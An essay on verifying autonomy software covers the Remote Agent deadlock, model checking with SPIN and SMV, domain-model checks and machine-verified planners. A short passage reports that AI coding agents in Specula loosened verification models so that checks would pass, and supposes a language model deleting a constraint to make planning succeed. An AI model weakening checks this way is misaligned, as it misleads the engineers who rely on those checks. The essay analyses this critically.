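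The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system testing on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight testbed. Bernard and colleagues write that the threads had run thousands of such races on the ground without a deadlock. That is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the gap. The chance that 5,000 races all end safely is

0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

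The odds in flight may also have differed from those on the ground, because thread timing is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. More hours on the testbed would have produced more races, but not necessarily with the spacecraft's timing.

The team quickly wrote a patch. They also designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested the two together overnight. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but declined to send the patch. They thought it had not been tested enough, and the ground record suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. The team prepared a procedure in case it did. On 21 May the new scenario ran to the end and completed the objectives, although a sensor message was lost on its way to Remote Agent, leaving it with a wrong estimate of the ion engine's state.

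The managers' decision depended on how often the deadlock would occur. A counterexample from a model checker like SPIN shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The managers had only the ground tests to judge that from, and those were poor evidence. SPIN could perhaps have confirmed that the patch closed the gap, but not that it left everything outside the model unaffected.

### A weekend reconstruction

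Havelund's group at Ames offered to help when they heard about the failure. That Friday, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group gave themselves the weekend, and knew only that the trouble involved an exchange of signals between a planner process and an executive process.

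They split into two teams. The first read through the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked questionable. On Saturday afternoon it gave them to the second team and explained the data structures, but didn't say which part it suspected. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code. It then wrote a small model in Java and ran it through Java PathFinder, a translator from Java to Promela the Ames group had built after the 1997 study. By Sunday morning SPIN had reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

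The 1997 search found the same mistake that later caused the flight deadlock, but in different code. Programmers wrote the code that failed after the 1997 study had ended, so the search could not have found the deadlock itself. Pecheur's claim in the slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* that verification found the flight bug "two years ago" is therefore too generous. No one extended the study to the new code. Its purpose was to evaluate the technique, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive.

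The weekend result has a similar limit. Members of both teams noticed that the suspicious code resembled the 1997 error, which narrowed the search considerably, and the model checker then confirmed their suspicion. This was useful and quick, since the simplified Java model took only about two hours to extract. But the experiment does not show that the group would have found the deadlock by starting from the whole executive with no failure to explain. Arguably, the 1997 study should have led someone to look through all new code for the same pattern, which would not have required a model checker.

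Hundreds of hours of testing missed a mistake of a kind that SPIN had found in seconds, and the mistake then stopped a spacecraft's executive. Although the 1997 model was informal and incomplete, it was good enough to expose that kind of mistake.

Ron Garret, who designed the special-purpose language in which the team programmed the executive, later gave his own explanation in *LISP in Space*, an episode of the CoRecursive podcast. He remembers a formal proof that programs written purely in his language could not deadlock. A programmer working under him couldn't express what he needed in the language, so he called a lower-level Lisp function, and the proof no longer applied. Garret blames himself for not making the rule against such calls clear. His account dates from more than 20 years after the flight, and part of it conflicts with NASA's report. He recalls that the team restarted the blocked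 scenario by sending the missing event by hand, whereas Bernard and colleagues write that they stopped it and flew a new one. If he is right about the cause, the proof depended on a rule that nobody enforced, although a simple program could have enforced it by searching the code for forbidden function calls.

### The cost of modelling by hand

SPIN's searches took seconds, but preparing the model took much longer. Havelund and colleagues put the 1997 modelling at about 12 person-weeks, spread over six calendar weeks, and the verification at about one week. Most of the modelling time was spent deciding what to leave out and translating Lisp into a much less expressive language. *Practical Model Checking*, a set of slides on NASA's experience, puts the rate for Remote Agent at about 30 lines of code per person-day. (Dividing 3,000 lines by 12 five-day weeks gives 50 lines per person-day, so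 the slides may count the work differently.) By 2002 the rate on other software had reached 1,000 lines per person-day, helped by tools such as Java PathFinder. According to the same slides, the successes were in detecting errors, not in full verification, and the model checker runs out of memory on most real programs.

Java PathFinder automated the translation, but people still had to choose what to leave out of the model. For example, an event counter that can rise forever gives infinitely many states. In the weekend model, the group therefore limited the counter to three values, after which it restarted from zero. This shortcut is reasonable, but it could mislead in another program. If three events arrived between two comparisons, the counter would return to its earlier value and the model would behave as if nothing had happened.

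The group later built a tool that removes such counters more safely. The user names a fact that matters, here whether the thread's remembered count equals the event count, and the tool replaces both numbers with a single true-or-false variable. An automated logic program works out how to update this variable. When an event arrives, "equal" changes from true to false. If it was already false and the tool can't work out the new value, the model checker tries both. The simplified program has every behaviour of the original and perhaps some extra ones, so a property that holds in every run of the simplified program also holds in the original. But a counterexample may be an extra behaviour that the original can't produce. If the user picks unhelpful facts, there may be so many extra behaviours that the search is useless.

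### A NASA architecture for small aircraft

People still build such models by hand. In 2024, Humphrey and Muñoz's *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* applied SPIN to ICAROUS, a NASA prototype that lets an uncrewed aircraft follow a flight plan while avoiding other traffic and forbidden areas. Its decision-making module contains handlers, which are pieces of code for phases such as takeoff, cruise and landing. Each handler has a trigger, and when several triggers are true, the program runs the handler with the highest priority.

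The developers already knew that something was wrong. The handler that should start the flight plan after takeoff never triggered, and they had added code to run it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz modelled three components of the system, with a plan of fixed length and between one and three time steps to reach each waypoint. They found three faults, each of which came to light only after they had repaired the one before:

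| Property | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The mission state eventually becomes "flight" | No code ever set it to "flight", so the program looped forever after takeoff | Set the state when the takeoff handler finishes |
| The program sends the flight plan exactly once | The handler restarted repeatedly and sent the plan each time | Send the plan when the handler starts, and keep the handler running |
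| The flight-plan handler starts and later shuts down | The landing handler replaced it without running its shutdown code | Run the shutdown code before switching |

The first fault is a livelock, in which a program runs forever without making progress. A search for deadlocks, which are states with no next step, would miss it, so tools need a separate check. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), which deals with automatically generated programs for supervising robots, proposes an audit that looks first for deadlocks and then for regions from which the robot can no longer reach its goal.

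After the repairs, the ICAROUS model satisfied the properties that Humphrey and Muñoz fully checked. They also wanted to prove that the aircraft reaches all the waypoints in order, but SPIN could not complete the search even with much more memory, so they checked only the last two waypoints. They then made the same repairs in an experimental copy of the real code, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The remaining test involved the traffic monitor, which the model had left out.

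ICAROUS is weaker evidence for model checking than Remote Agent is. The modelled version runs as a single thread, and Humphrey and Muñoz found all three faults by simulating the model and reading the output. SPIN's counterexamples confirmed the faults, and its searches then showed that the repairs worked in every run of the model. Much of the benefit probably came from having a small, readable model of a large program written in two languages. Another version runs its components in separate threads, and the order of events sometimes makes its integration tests fail. Humphrey and Muñoz chose SPIN with that version in mind, but had not yet modelled it.

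### Models that a program writes

For some robots, an engineer no longer has to write the verification model. Many robot controllers are now behaviour trees, in which the leaves are checks and actions and the branches determine which leaf runs next. The program goes through the tree from the top at regular intervals, called ticks. Because the tree has a simple, regular structure, a tool can translate it into a verification model automatically. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents one such translation.

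In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present a tool that generates both a verification model and runnable code from one description of a behavior tree. They limit the size of the search mainly by treating a whole tick as a single transition. In a small drone example, two ticks take 15 transitions when each node is modeled separately and two with this technique. The tool has handled trees of up to 2,055 nodes. When they rebuilt a drone controller of more than 30 nodes from another verification project, the tool revealed a previously unreported violation of a battery-priority rule.

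Treating a tick as one step assumes that the environment changes only between ticks, as Serbinowska and colleagues state. In Remote Agent's executive, the event that caused the failure arrived between a check and the action that followed it. A model that joins the check and the action into one step cannot represent that fault. The assumption is harmless if the robot's software freezes its sensor readings during each tick. If a new reading can arrive partway through a tick, the model checker will report that the tree is correct and the robot may still fail.

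Ordinary program code is harder to translate into a model because someone has to decide which details matter. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses AI coding agents for this job. The agents read a program's code, documents and bug reports, work out which properties it should satisfy, and write a verification model for each risky scenario. A model checker then searches the models. Earlier models of this kind had taken team members months to write, whereas Specula's complete runs took 1.4 to 9.9 hours. On 48 systems, mostly distributed software such as databases, it found 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking. Half of the counterexamples from its exhaustive searches had nine steps or fewer.

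Specula also tests whether the model matches the code, which the Remote Agent group did not do systematically in 1997. The agents record real runs of the program and check that the model can reproduce them. This check is not enough by itself, because a useless model in which the daemon could wake or sleep at any time would also reproduce every recorded run of Remote Agent. Cheng and colleagues found that agents do loosen models in this way, so Specula also checks each repaired model against the properties that the system must satisfy. A model that allows too much will usually violate them. The searches stop at a fixed depth or time, so finding no violation does not prove that none exists.

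One of the bugs was a deadlock that had been in libgomp, a widely used library for running programs on several processors at once, since 2021. It occurs when a thread finishes its task just after all the others have gone to sleep and its wake-up signal fails to mark that there is work to do, so no thread can continue. Specula turned the counterexample into an ordinary test by inserting a precisely timed pause in one thread, after which the deadlock occurred on every run. In Remote Agent's executive, a pause between the check and the wait, long enough for an event to arrive, would have exposed the deadlock on the ground in the same way, but someone would first have had to know where to put it.

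## How can a mission's domain model be checked before use?

A domain model needs much less preparation for model checking than Remote Agent's executive did. Modelling part of the executive for SPIN took weeks, largely because the Ames group had to decide which details to omit. The author of a domain model has already omitted most of the detail. The model has no threads or memory management and only lists what each component or action can do and under what conditions, which is nearly what a model checker takes as input.

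Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) wrote in the preface to *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that experience had shown most errors in planning systems were in their domain models. A faulty model may contradict itself, leave something out, or describe the machine incorrectly. A model checker can find contradictions and many gaps by examining the model alone, but it cannot compare the model with the machine.

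### Three translations

Pecheur argued that a domain model can usually go into a model checker without further simplification, whereas conventional control software of similar complexity cannot. A program can then do all the translation, and the engineer never has to learn the checker's language. Three things need translating:

- the domain model, which becomes a verification model
- the property, which the engineer writes in the domain model's notation and the checker needs in its own logic
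- the counterexample, which has to come back in the names that the engineer used

The toy rover can illustrate the process. So far, each of its actions has happened in a single step, so the rover is never in motion. To represent motion, we can split each drive and each picture into a start and a finish, and subtract the energy each one uses from the battery when it starts. Suppose also that the rock comes into view as soon as the rover leaves the lander. Starting a picture should then require that the rock is in view, the camera is warm, the battery is at least 5, and the rover is still, but the engineer forgets the last precondition.

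The safety property is

always ¬(rover moving ∧ picture in progress)

and a model checker would return a counterexample such as this one:

| Step | Rover | Camera | Picture | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | still | cold | none | 10 |
| Warm up camera | still | warm | none | 9 |
| Start driving to the rock | moving | warm | none | 5 |
| Start picture | moving | warm | in progress | 2 |

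A planner could easily choose this sequence, because taking the picture on the way saves the step of stopping first.

If the engineer adds the missing precondition, the checker finds no more violations, but that result holds only for the starting state it was given, with 10 units of battery. Nothing in the model prevents the rover from driving off while a picture is in progress. The checker doesn't find this flaw because the rover has only 2 units left once the picture starts, and a drive needs 6. If the rover started with 14 units, it would have 10 on reaching the rock, 9 after warming up the camera and 6 after starting the picture, so it could then drive away. Starting a drive therefore needs its own precondition, "no picture in progress".

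### From Livingstone to SMV

NASA Ames and Carnegie Mellon University built a translator of this kind for Livingstone, Remote Agent's diagnosis program. It converts Livingstone's domain models into input for SMV, a symbolic model checker, as Pecheur and Simmons describe in *From Livingstone to SMV*.

A Livingstone model gives each component a set of modes, some of them faults. A valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and its flow can be off, low, nominal or high. In the closed mode the flow must be off, and an "open" command moves the valve from closed to open. Most of the translation to SMV is straightforward because SMV uses almost the same form of statement and all components step together in both systems. The main difficulty was translating names, since Livingstone's `(flow valve-1)` becomes `ispp.inlet.valve-1.flow` in SMV. The translator keeps a dictionary of these names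 and uses it in reverse to translate counterexamples.

Here is a property in Livingstone's notation and then in SMV's:

`(all (globally (implies (on (heater h1)) (high (temp t1)))))`

`AG ((h1.mode = on) -> (t1.temp = high))`

Both mean that whenever heater 1 is on, temperature 1 is high. In SMV's logic, A means "in every run", G "at every moment", E "in some run" and F "eventually". AG (broken → EF working) therefore means that from every broken state, some sequence of steps leads back to a working one. This property is useful for a spacecraft, but the "always" and "eventually" of ordinary temporal logic can't express it, because they describe what happens in each run and not what remains possible.

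The translator can also account for how likely each failure is. It turns each probability into a whole number by counting powers of ten, so 0.01 becomes 2 and 0.001 becomes 3. The number for several simultaneous failures is the sum of their numbers. An engineer can then ask whether the system can recover from every combination of failures with a total below 3, and ignore the less likely ones. The method is rough, but the probabilities it starts from are usually rough estimates too.

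### Exactly one transition

Each mode in a Livingstone model has a list of transitions, each with a guard, the condition that triggers it. Exactly one guard must hold at every step. Suppose a heater's "off" mode has two transitions, one that switches it to "on" if the command is "on" and one that keeps it "off" if power is low. This breaks the rule because both guards hold when the command is "on" and power is low, and neither holds when the command is not "on" and power is not low.

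| Command | Power | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| on | normal | on |
| on | low | both on and off |
| none | normal | unspecified |
| none | low | off |

If the guards in mode m are c₁ to cₖ, the model is complete if

always (mode = m → c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₖ)

and consistent if, for every pair of different guards cᵢ and cⱼ,

always (mode = m → ¬(cᵢ ∧ cⱼ))

The translator writes these properties automatically, so the engineer only has to name the component.

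A search for deadlocks would not find the contradiction in the heater's second row, because Livingstone's models allow a component to fail at any moment, so there is always a next step. In the SMV version, a heater with a "broken" mode could satisfy both transitions by breaking. The model would then imply that switching on the heater at low power always breaks it.

Pecheur and Simmons found several bugs in the Deep Space 1 models this way. They call the bugs minor, but extensive conventional testing had missed them. The translator revealed more serious faults in less thoroughly tested models of two mobile robots' drive systems. In *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan list inconsistent guards, missing transitions, and modes that the robot could never enter because their conditions contradicted those of another component.

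These checks cover only the model, but whether Livingstone would diagnose a particular fault correctly also depends on its engine and the sensor data.

### A model with 10⁵⁰ states

The largest model came from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, where engineers were developing a plant to make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. Pecheur and Simmons report that the model had 10⁵⁰ states and that SMV processed it in under a minute. (Some copies of the paper have lost the superscript and give "1050 states".) Pecheur's 2001 slides, *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts*, confirm the scale, though by then the model had grown to 7.16 × 10⁵⁵ reachable states.

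The timing is less certain. According to the 2001 slides, ordinary SMV ran out of memory on the full model, and a modified version took less than a minute. *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, a later overview by Pecheur, gives "less than a minute" for an early version with 10¹⁷ states and "a matter of minutes" for the one with 10⁵⁵. Either time is remarkably short, since a checker that visited a billion states per second, one at a time, would need about 10³⁹ years for the larger model.

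Symbolic search works on whole sets of states at once, using a formula to describe each set. It starts with a formula for all the initial states and combines it with a formula for the transitions to get every state reachable in one step. It adds those states to the set and repeats until a round produces nothing new. The number of rounds depends on how many steps the farthest state is from the start, not on how many states there are. In the propellant plant, every state is at most three transitions from the start. Valves and tanks follow no schedule, so almost any command or failure can occur at any moment, and very few steps lead to an enormous number of states.

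Each round can still be slow if the formulas grow large. SMV stores a formula as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one yes/no variable at a time and merges identical parts. Diagrams with fewer variables tend to be smaller. The modified SMV looked for variables whose values followed from others and replaced them with the corresponding expressions, eliminating 209 of the plant's 588 variables. It then took 29 seconds to check that all 163 component modes were reachable.

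The aim was for spacecraft engineers to use the checker without reading or writing any SMV. But according to Pecheur's later overview, the developer in charge of the trial at Kennedy faced a steep learning curve. The translator removed the need to learn SMV's syntax, but users still had to decide which properties to check and work out what caused each violation. A counterexample lists the states that led to a violation, but doesn't identify which of their many values was responsible.

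### Planner models and time

Researchers at Ames tried the same approach on a planner's domain model in 1998. Pecheur reports that they translated a small model of a robot, written in the language of Remote Agent's planner, by hand for three model checkers. SMV took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi, which visit states one by one, each took about 30 seconds. The analysis found several flaws that testing had missed.

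SMV was faster partly because the planner's constraints translated directly into SMV statements, whereas SPIN and Murphi needed a large loop to simulate them. The constraints also ruled out very little, so many states were reachable at any time, and SMV could describe them all at once with a formula. The comparison used only one small model, so it doesn't establish that SMV would be 600 times faster on others.

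All three checkers kept the order of events but ignored their durations. *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, by Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, gives an example in which a rover waits at its spacecraft for up to 10 time units, drives to a rock in 5 to 20, and picks it up in 3 to 9. The rover therefore has the rock after 8 to 39 time units. A checker that ignores durations can confirm that the rover drives before it picks up the rock, but it can't detect that a deadline of 7 is impossible to meet.

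Khatib and colleagues used UPPAAL, a model checker with clocks. They gave each part of the planner's model its own clock, and turned each minimum duration into a condition for leaving a state and each maximum into a limit on how long it could stay there. Their method worked for small models, but they judged complete planner models much too complex to translate without simplification. This weakens Pecheur's argument that domain models can go into a checker as they are. The argument holds well for Livingstone's models, in which every quantity has a few possible values, but less well for planner models with durations and continuous quantities.

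*Automated Testing of Planning Models*, by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, describes a translator from the language of Aspen, another NASA planner, to SPIN. The translator also leaves out durations and real numbers. To obtain a plan, the engineer has SPIN check the claim that no run reaches the goal, and any counterexample is a plan.

They demonstrated it on a model of a rover that drills a hole, stores the results and transmits them. In SPIN's first plan, the rover transmitted before drilling, because the model did not require the data buffer to be full. After they corrected this, SPIN found no counterexample, which usually means that a model is safe but here meant that the rover had no plan for completing its task. The rover starts with 75 units of power and gains 25 by charging. Drilling takes 70 and transmitting 30, which would leave it with 0, but the model sets a minimum of 10. Raising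 both the starting charge and the battery's capacity by 10 solved the problem.

They also translated the roughly 7,300-line domain model, with over 100 activities, that Aspen used on the satellite Earth Observing One. They checked whether any activity could write to the onboard recorder while another was reading from it. SPIN explored 2.5 billion states in eight hours on eight processors and found no violation, but it did not finish the search. Without the total number of states, this result can't be converted into a level of confidence.

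### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

A domain model allows many runs that achieve no goal. For example, the toy rover can drive to the rock and back without taking a picture, which uses all but 2 units of its battery. If an engineer requires that the battery never fall to 2 without a picture, a model checker will report this trip as a violation, although no planner with the goal of taking a picture would return it. If the engineer then forbids the rover to drive home without a picture, no plan becomes safer, and the team can no longer call the rover back for another reason.

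Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, raise this objection against most earlier work. In one study they cite, a planner had to schedule five activities that each fill one block of a four-block data buffer, and could use two other activities to empty it. The model checker returned a sequence that ran both emptying activities first, while the buffer was still empty, which left no room for the fifth filling activity. Shrinah and Eder point out that a sound planner would reject this sequence because it doesn't achieve the goal.

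The sequence is not an unsafe plan, but it may still be useful to know about. It is a dead end that the planner might have to back out of during its search, and too much backtracking can make a planner run out of time, as Remote Agent's did.

Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to include the goal in the property. For a safety property p and a goal g, the checker receives

p′ = ¬(eventually ¬p ∧ eventually g)

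A counterexample to p′ must both violate the safety property p and reach the goal g. The method also blocks every action once g holds, because a planner stops there. The checker then no longer reports the rover's pointless trip, which leaves too little power for a picture. It still reports the picture taken on the move, because that sequence violates p and reaches g.

The method was tested on a planning problem about cave diving. A diver carries up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim between locations and one for each photograph. The safety rule is that the diver must never be in the cave without oxygen.

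| What the checker received | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The safety rule alone | The diver swims in with one tank and is stranded |
| The rule and the goal of a photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and is stranded |
| The rule and the goal of a photograph and a safe return | The diver completes the dive, then goes back in and is stranded |
| The same, with all actions blocked after the goal | None |

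Shrinah and Eder dismiss the second counterexample because a goal without a safe return is not a legitimate one. But it shows that the domain model doesn't keep the diver alive unless the goal includes a safe return. If an operator forgets to include one, a sound planner may produce a fatal plan. Whether to count this as a fault in the model depends on how far the people or programs that set the mission's goals can be trusted.

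Including the goal can make the search smaller or larger. In trials with SPIN, the new method visited fewer states than an ordinary check when the model was safe, because it stopped at the goal. It visited more states when a violation occurred before the goal, because it had to keep searching until it also found a path to the goal.

The main limitation is that each result covers only one starting state and one goal. Shrinah and Eder consider this acceptable because a planner also works on one problem at a time, and they expect many applications to have few enough goals to check them all. This argument is less convincing for a spacecraft that replans after faults, since each fault can produce a new starting state.

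They also limit their claims to planners that never include unnecessary steps, but their formula only blocks actions after the goal, so it still allows unnecessary ones before it. If a rule forbids switching on a certain heater, the checker could report a plan in which the rover switches it on for no reason and then takes the picture. This can cause a false alarm but can't hide an unsafe plan.

### Comparing two domain models

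Engineers often rewrite a domain model to make planning faster, and then need to check whether they have changed what the model allows. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that compares two models and counts them as functionally equivalent if they can solve the same planning problems, whatever objects those problems contain.

The definition uses a reach set, written Γ(D, Obj), which contains every pair of states (s, s′) such that some sequence of actions in model D leads from s to s′, given a set of objects Obj. Models D₁ and D₂ are equivalent if there is a one-to-one renaming F of the facts in D₁ such that

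Γ(F(D₁), Obj) = Γ(D₂, Obj) for every Obj

D-VAL compares the two models' actions rather than comparing these sets directly, because there are infinitely many possible sets of objects. First it uses a planner to find and remove macros, which are actions that combine several others. An automated logic solver then looks for a renaming that matches the remaining actions in one model with those in the other. In one test, D-VAL compared a transport model with a version that a planning competition had disguised with random names. It correctly matched "overcome" with load, "succumb" with unload and "feast" with move.

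Shrinah and colleagues ran 75 comparisons between 13 competition models and altered versions of them. Every comparison that produced a verdict took less than 43 seconds. Three verdicts surprised them, and in each case the tool was right. For example, they deleted an action from a model of a hiking trip and expected the altered model to differ from the original, but three other actions in sequence had the same effect.

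D-VAL can't always determine whether two models are equivalent. If a model has two actions with similar effects, such as a lift going up and a lift going down, the tool can sometimes prove equivalence but can never disprove it. Four of the 13 models had such actions. The tool also requires both models to have the same number of kinds of fact, and it doesn't handle durations or numerical quantities. It could not compare two versions of the toy rover's model, because of the battery, or two versions of Remote Agent's.

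Equivalence also doesn't preserve every property. Equivalent models reach the same states from the same starting point, so an invariant that holds in one also holds in the other. But a macro skips the states in between, so a rule that the rover must pass through one state before reaching another could hold in one model and fail in the other.

### Domain models written by language models

A language model can draft a domain model from a written description of a machine, or repair one that doesn't work. Some of its errors are easy to detect, such as an undeclared name, which stops a planner from loading the domain model. But if a draft omits "rover still" from the preconditions for taking a picture, the planner will load it anyway, because the draft is valid even though it's wrong about the rover.

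Checking whether a planner can find a plan with the draft model exposes models that are too strict, but not models that are too loose, because removing a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid. The test may also encourage bad repairs. When SPIN found no plan for the drilling rover, Havelund and colleagues raised the starting charge. Deleting the 10-unit minimum would also have produced a plan, and a language model given only the fact that planning had failed might well make that change.

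Specula's AI agents loosened some of their verification models in much the same way. Specula's remedy is to check each repair against required properties, which would suit domain models too. For example, a repair that deleted the drilling rover's minimum charge would fail a separate requirement that the charge never falls below 10. More specific feedback would also help, such as the conflicting facts that the language model receives in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*. Neither of these 2026 systems writes domain models.

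The properties should come from a different source than the draft. If one language model writes both from the same description and misreads a sentence, the error may appear in both, and the check will pass. Comparing the draft with a trusted model would avoid this problem, and Shrinah and colleagues suggest using D-VAL, which makes such comparisons, to evaluate programs that learn domain models. But a trusted model is usually available only for benchmarks, since a team that had one for its spacecraft would not need a draft.

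### Does the model describe the machine?

None of these tools can determine whether a domain model matches the real machine. In Livingstone's model, a closed valve has no flow. If the real valve leaks when it is cold, the model's guards can still be consistent and complete, every mode can still be reachable, and an equivalent model will contain the same mistake. Simmons and colleagues treat how the software interacts with its environment as a separate problem, which they set aside because environments are very complex to model and, in their view, not at all well understood.

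Model checking can help hardware engineers find errors in a domain model. Few of them will read several thousand lines closely enough to notice a wrong constraint, but they can quickly judge its consequences. If a checker shows that a tank can fill while both of its valves are closed, a propulsion engineer will know that the model is wrong. This only works if somebody thinks to check the tank, and a leak that nobody has imagined will be missing from both the model and the properties being checked.

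Engineers can detect such a leak by operating the valve, recording the flow, and comparing it with the model's prediction. One clear disagreement refutes the model, but agreement supports it only for the conditions they tried. For example, a valve that seals well in a warm laboratory may still leak in the cold of space.

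## Can a reasoning engine be verified once and reused on every mission?

A correct domain model is of little use if the engine that reads it is faulty. In 2000 Pecheur argued that mission engineers should not have to check the engine themselves. An engine changes much less than a domain model, and it usually consists of a few published algorithms that researchers have examined closely. The engine's designers could prove it correct "once and for all", and mission developers could then trust it as C programmers trust their compilers. In this analogy, a domain model is a program in an unusual language, and the engine runs it.

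Compilers, however, have earned much of their trust through use. Programmers run a popular C compiler on millions of programs, so somebody soon notices a serious fault, but a planning engine might have only a few dozen users. Remote Agent's testers found 57 bugs in their engine, so trusting it in advance would have been a mistake. Planners also often run out of time on valid problems, which compilers rarely do, so "correct" needs a more careful definition for a planner.

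### Soundness, completeness and termination

A proof could show that an engine is sound, meaning every plan it returns is valid, and complete, meaning it eventually finds a plan whenever one exists. It could also show that the engine terminates, meaning it stops after a finite number of steps on every problem, including those with no plan.

A program that always answers "no plan" is sound and terminates, but it isn't complete. A program that tries every sequence of actions, shortest first, is sound and complete, but it runs forever if no plan exists. Even an engine with all three properties may not converge, because a finite number of steps can take longer than the mission.

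### Why a simple planner is sound

Forward search is one of the simplest ways to plan:

1. Put the starting state on a list, with an empty plan beside it.
2. Take a state off the list. If the goal holds there, return the plan beside it.
3. Otherwise, find every action whose preconditions hold in that state, and work out the state that each one produces. Add each state that the search has not met before to the list, with the extended plan beside it.
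4. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, report that there is no plan.

The proof of soundness uses the invariant that every plan on the list can run from the starting state and ends in the state recorded with it. This is true at first because the empty plan leaves the starting state unchanged. Step 3 keeps it true because it adds an action only where the action's preconditions hold and records the state that the action produces. So when step 2 returns a plan, the plan can run and ends in a state where the goal holds, which is the definition of a valid plan.

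Proving completeness requires another invariant. For each state the search has met, either the state is still on the list or the search has met all its successors. So if the list becomes empty, the search has met every reachable state without finding the goal. The search terminates because each state joins the list only once. The toy rover has six reachable states, so its search ends after at most six rounds.

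None of these arguments depends on which state the planner takes off the list next, so they can be reused with the many heuristics that change only this order. But the termination argument requires a finite number of states, and a model with unbounded quantities may have infinitely many.

*A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) presents proofs of this kind in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Six invariants cover the soundness and completeness of four search algorithms, including A*. At each step, A* explores the state with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. If the heuristic never overestimates, the plan A* returns also has the lowest possible cost.

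To formalise the argument, Behnke and colleagues had to fill a small gap in the original 1968 proof about A*. The proof relied on an unstated assumption that, until the search ends, every optimal path to the goal contains a state that the search has not finished with. The assumption is true, but a proof assistant requires it to be proved. Behnke and colleagues also cite a 2025 result that A* can miss a plan on an infinite graph even with a perfect heuristic, contrary to what many researchers believed.

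### Planning by solving a formula

*Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) verifies a different kind of planner. The planner turns the question "is there a plan of at most h steps?" into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make the formula true. If the solver finds none, the planner tries a larger h.

For the rover's camera, the formula would include statements such as these, where the numbers are time steps:

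warm-up₁ → cold₁

warm-up₁ → warm₂

(cold₁ ∧ warm₂) → warm-up₁

The first two express the action's precondition and effect. The third prevents the camera from becoming warm without a cause. If the solver finds suitable values, a decoder reads off which actions are true at each step, and those actions form the plan.

Abdulaziz and Kurz used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove two main theorems about the encoder and decoder, for any planning problem P:

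- If P has a valid plan of at most h actions, some set of values satisfies the formula for P and h.
- If the decoder turns a set of values into a plan, the plan is valid for P.

These theorems don't cover the SAT solver. A faulty solver can't make the planner return an invalid plan, because the decoder rejects values that don't satisfy the formula. But it could wrongly report that a formula has no solution, and the planner would then miss a plan. Other researchers have built verified SAT solvers, which would prevent this error.

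The program has about 1,200 lines and its proof about 17,500, roughly 15 times as many. The 2020 version relied on an unverified parser and an unverified grounder, which turns a general action such as "drive from A to B" into a separate action for each pair of places. According to Behnke and colleagues, the 2023 version includes a verified parser and grounder.

The verified encoder was about ten times slower than the one in Madagascar, an established unverified planner, and it often ran out of memory. In a logistics domain, the solver found solutions to 358 of the verified encoder's formulas and 986 of Madagascar's. In a transport domain, the counts were 2 and 78. But when the verified encoder produced a formula, the solver usually processed it faster than Madagascar's.

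The comparison also exposed faults in Madagascar. In at least 24 cases, it produced a formula with no solution although a plan of the required length existed. A program that checks finished plans could not have caught these errors, because there was no plan to check.

### Verified search in 2026

Behnke and colleagues' planner runs only on tiny problems. To find a state's neighbours, it checks every possible state to see whether an action connects the two. It took 24 minutes on a problem with 14 true-or-false variables and crashed on problems with 18. The team chose a design that would be easy to prove correct and left speed for later.

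In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) show that a verified planner can be fast. They compared LeanPlan, whose grounding and A* search are machine-checked, with Scorpion, a leading unverified planner. When neither planner used a heuristic, LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's, and LeanPlan solved 162 of 1,170 test problems while Scorpion solved 166. With heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348, and Scorpion in its recommended configuration solved 272.

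An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote LeanPlan's heuristics for each domain, along with proofs that they never overestimate. One domain involves a lift that carries passengers between floors. Let W be the number of passengers still waiting, R the number aboard, and F the number of other floors that the lift must visit. The heuristic's estimate is

2W + R + F

A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while a passenger already aboard only needs to leave. Each required floor takes at least one move. The estimate adds up these actions. The proof shows that no action can reduce this total by more than 1 and that the total is 0 once everyone has arrived, so the real number of remaining actions can't be lower than the estimate.

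LeanPlan's termination theorem is much less useful. Proofs in Lean can cover only programs that provably stop, so the search has a fixed budget, 2⁶² rounds by default. Pereira and colleagues proved that the search finishes if the budget exceeds N(N + 1) + 1, where N is the number of possible states. With n true-or-false facts, N is 2ⁿ, so the theorem guarantees that the default budget is enough only for problems with up to 30 facts. At a million rounds per second, using up that budget would take about 146,000 years, and a spacecraft's time limit would stop the search long before then.

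All three planners cover a much simpler language than Remote Agent's planner did:

| Planner | What the proofs cover | Language | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaziz and Kurz | Valid plans, and no missed plan up to a chosen length | Variables with finitely many values; no conditional effects | Encoding about 10 times slower than Madagascar's |
| Behnke and colleagues | Valid plans, no missed plans, lowest cost | True-or-false facts; actions with costs | Limit of 10 to 20 variables |
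| Pereira and colleagues | Valid plans, lowest cost | True-or-false facts; every action costs 1 | Search about 1.5 times slower than Scorpion's without heuristics |

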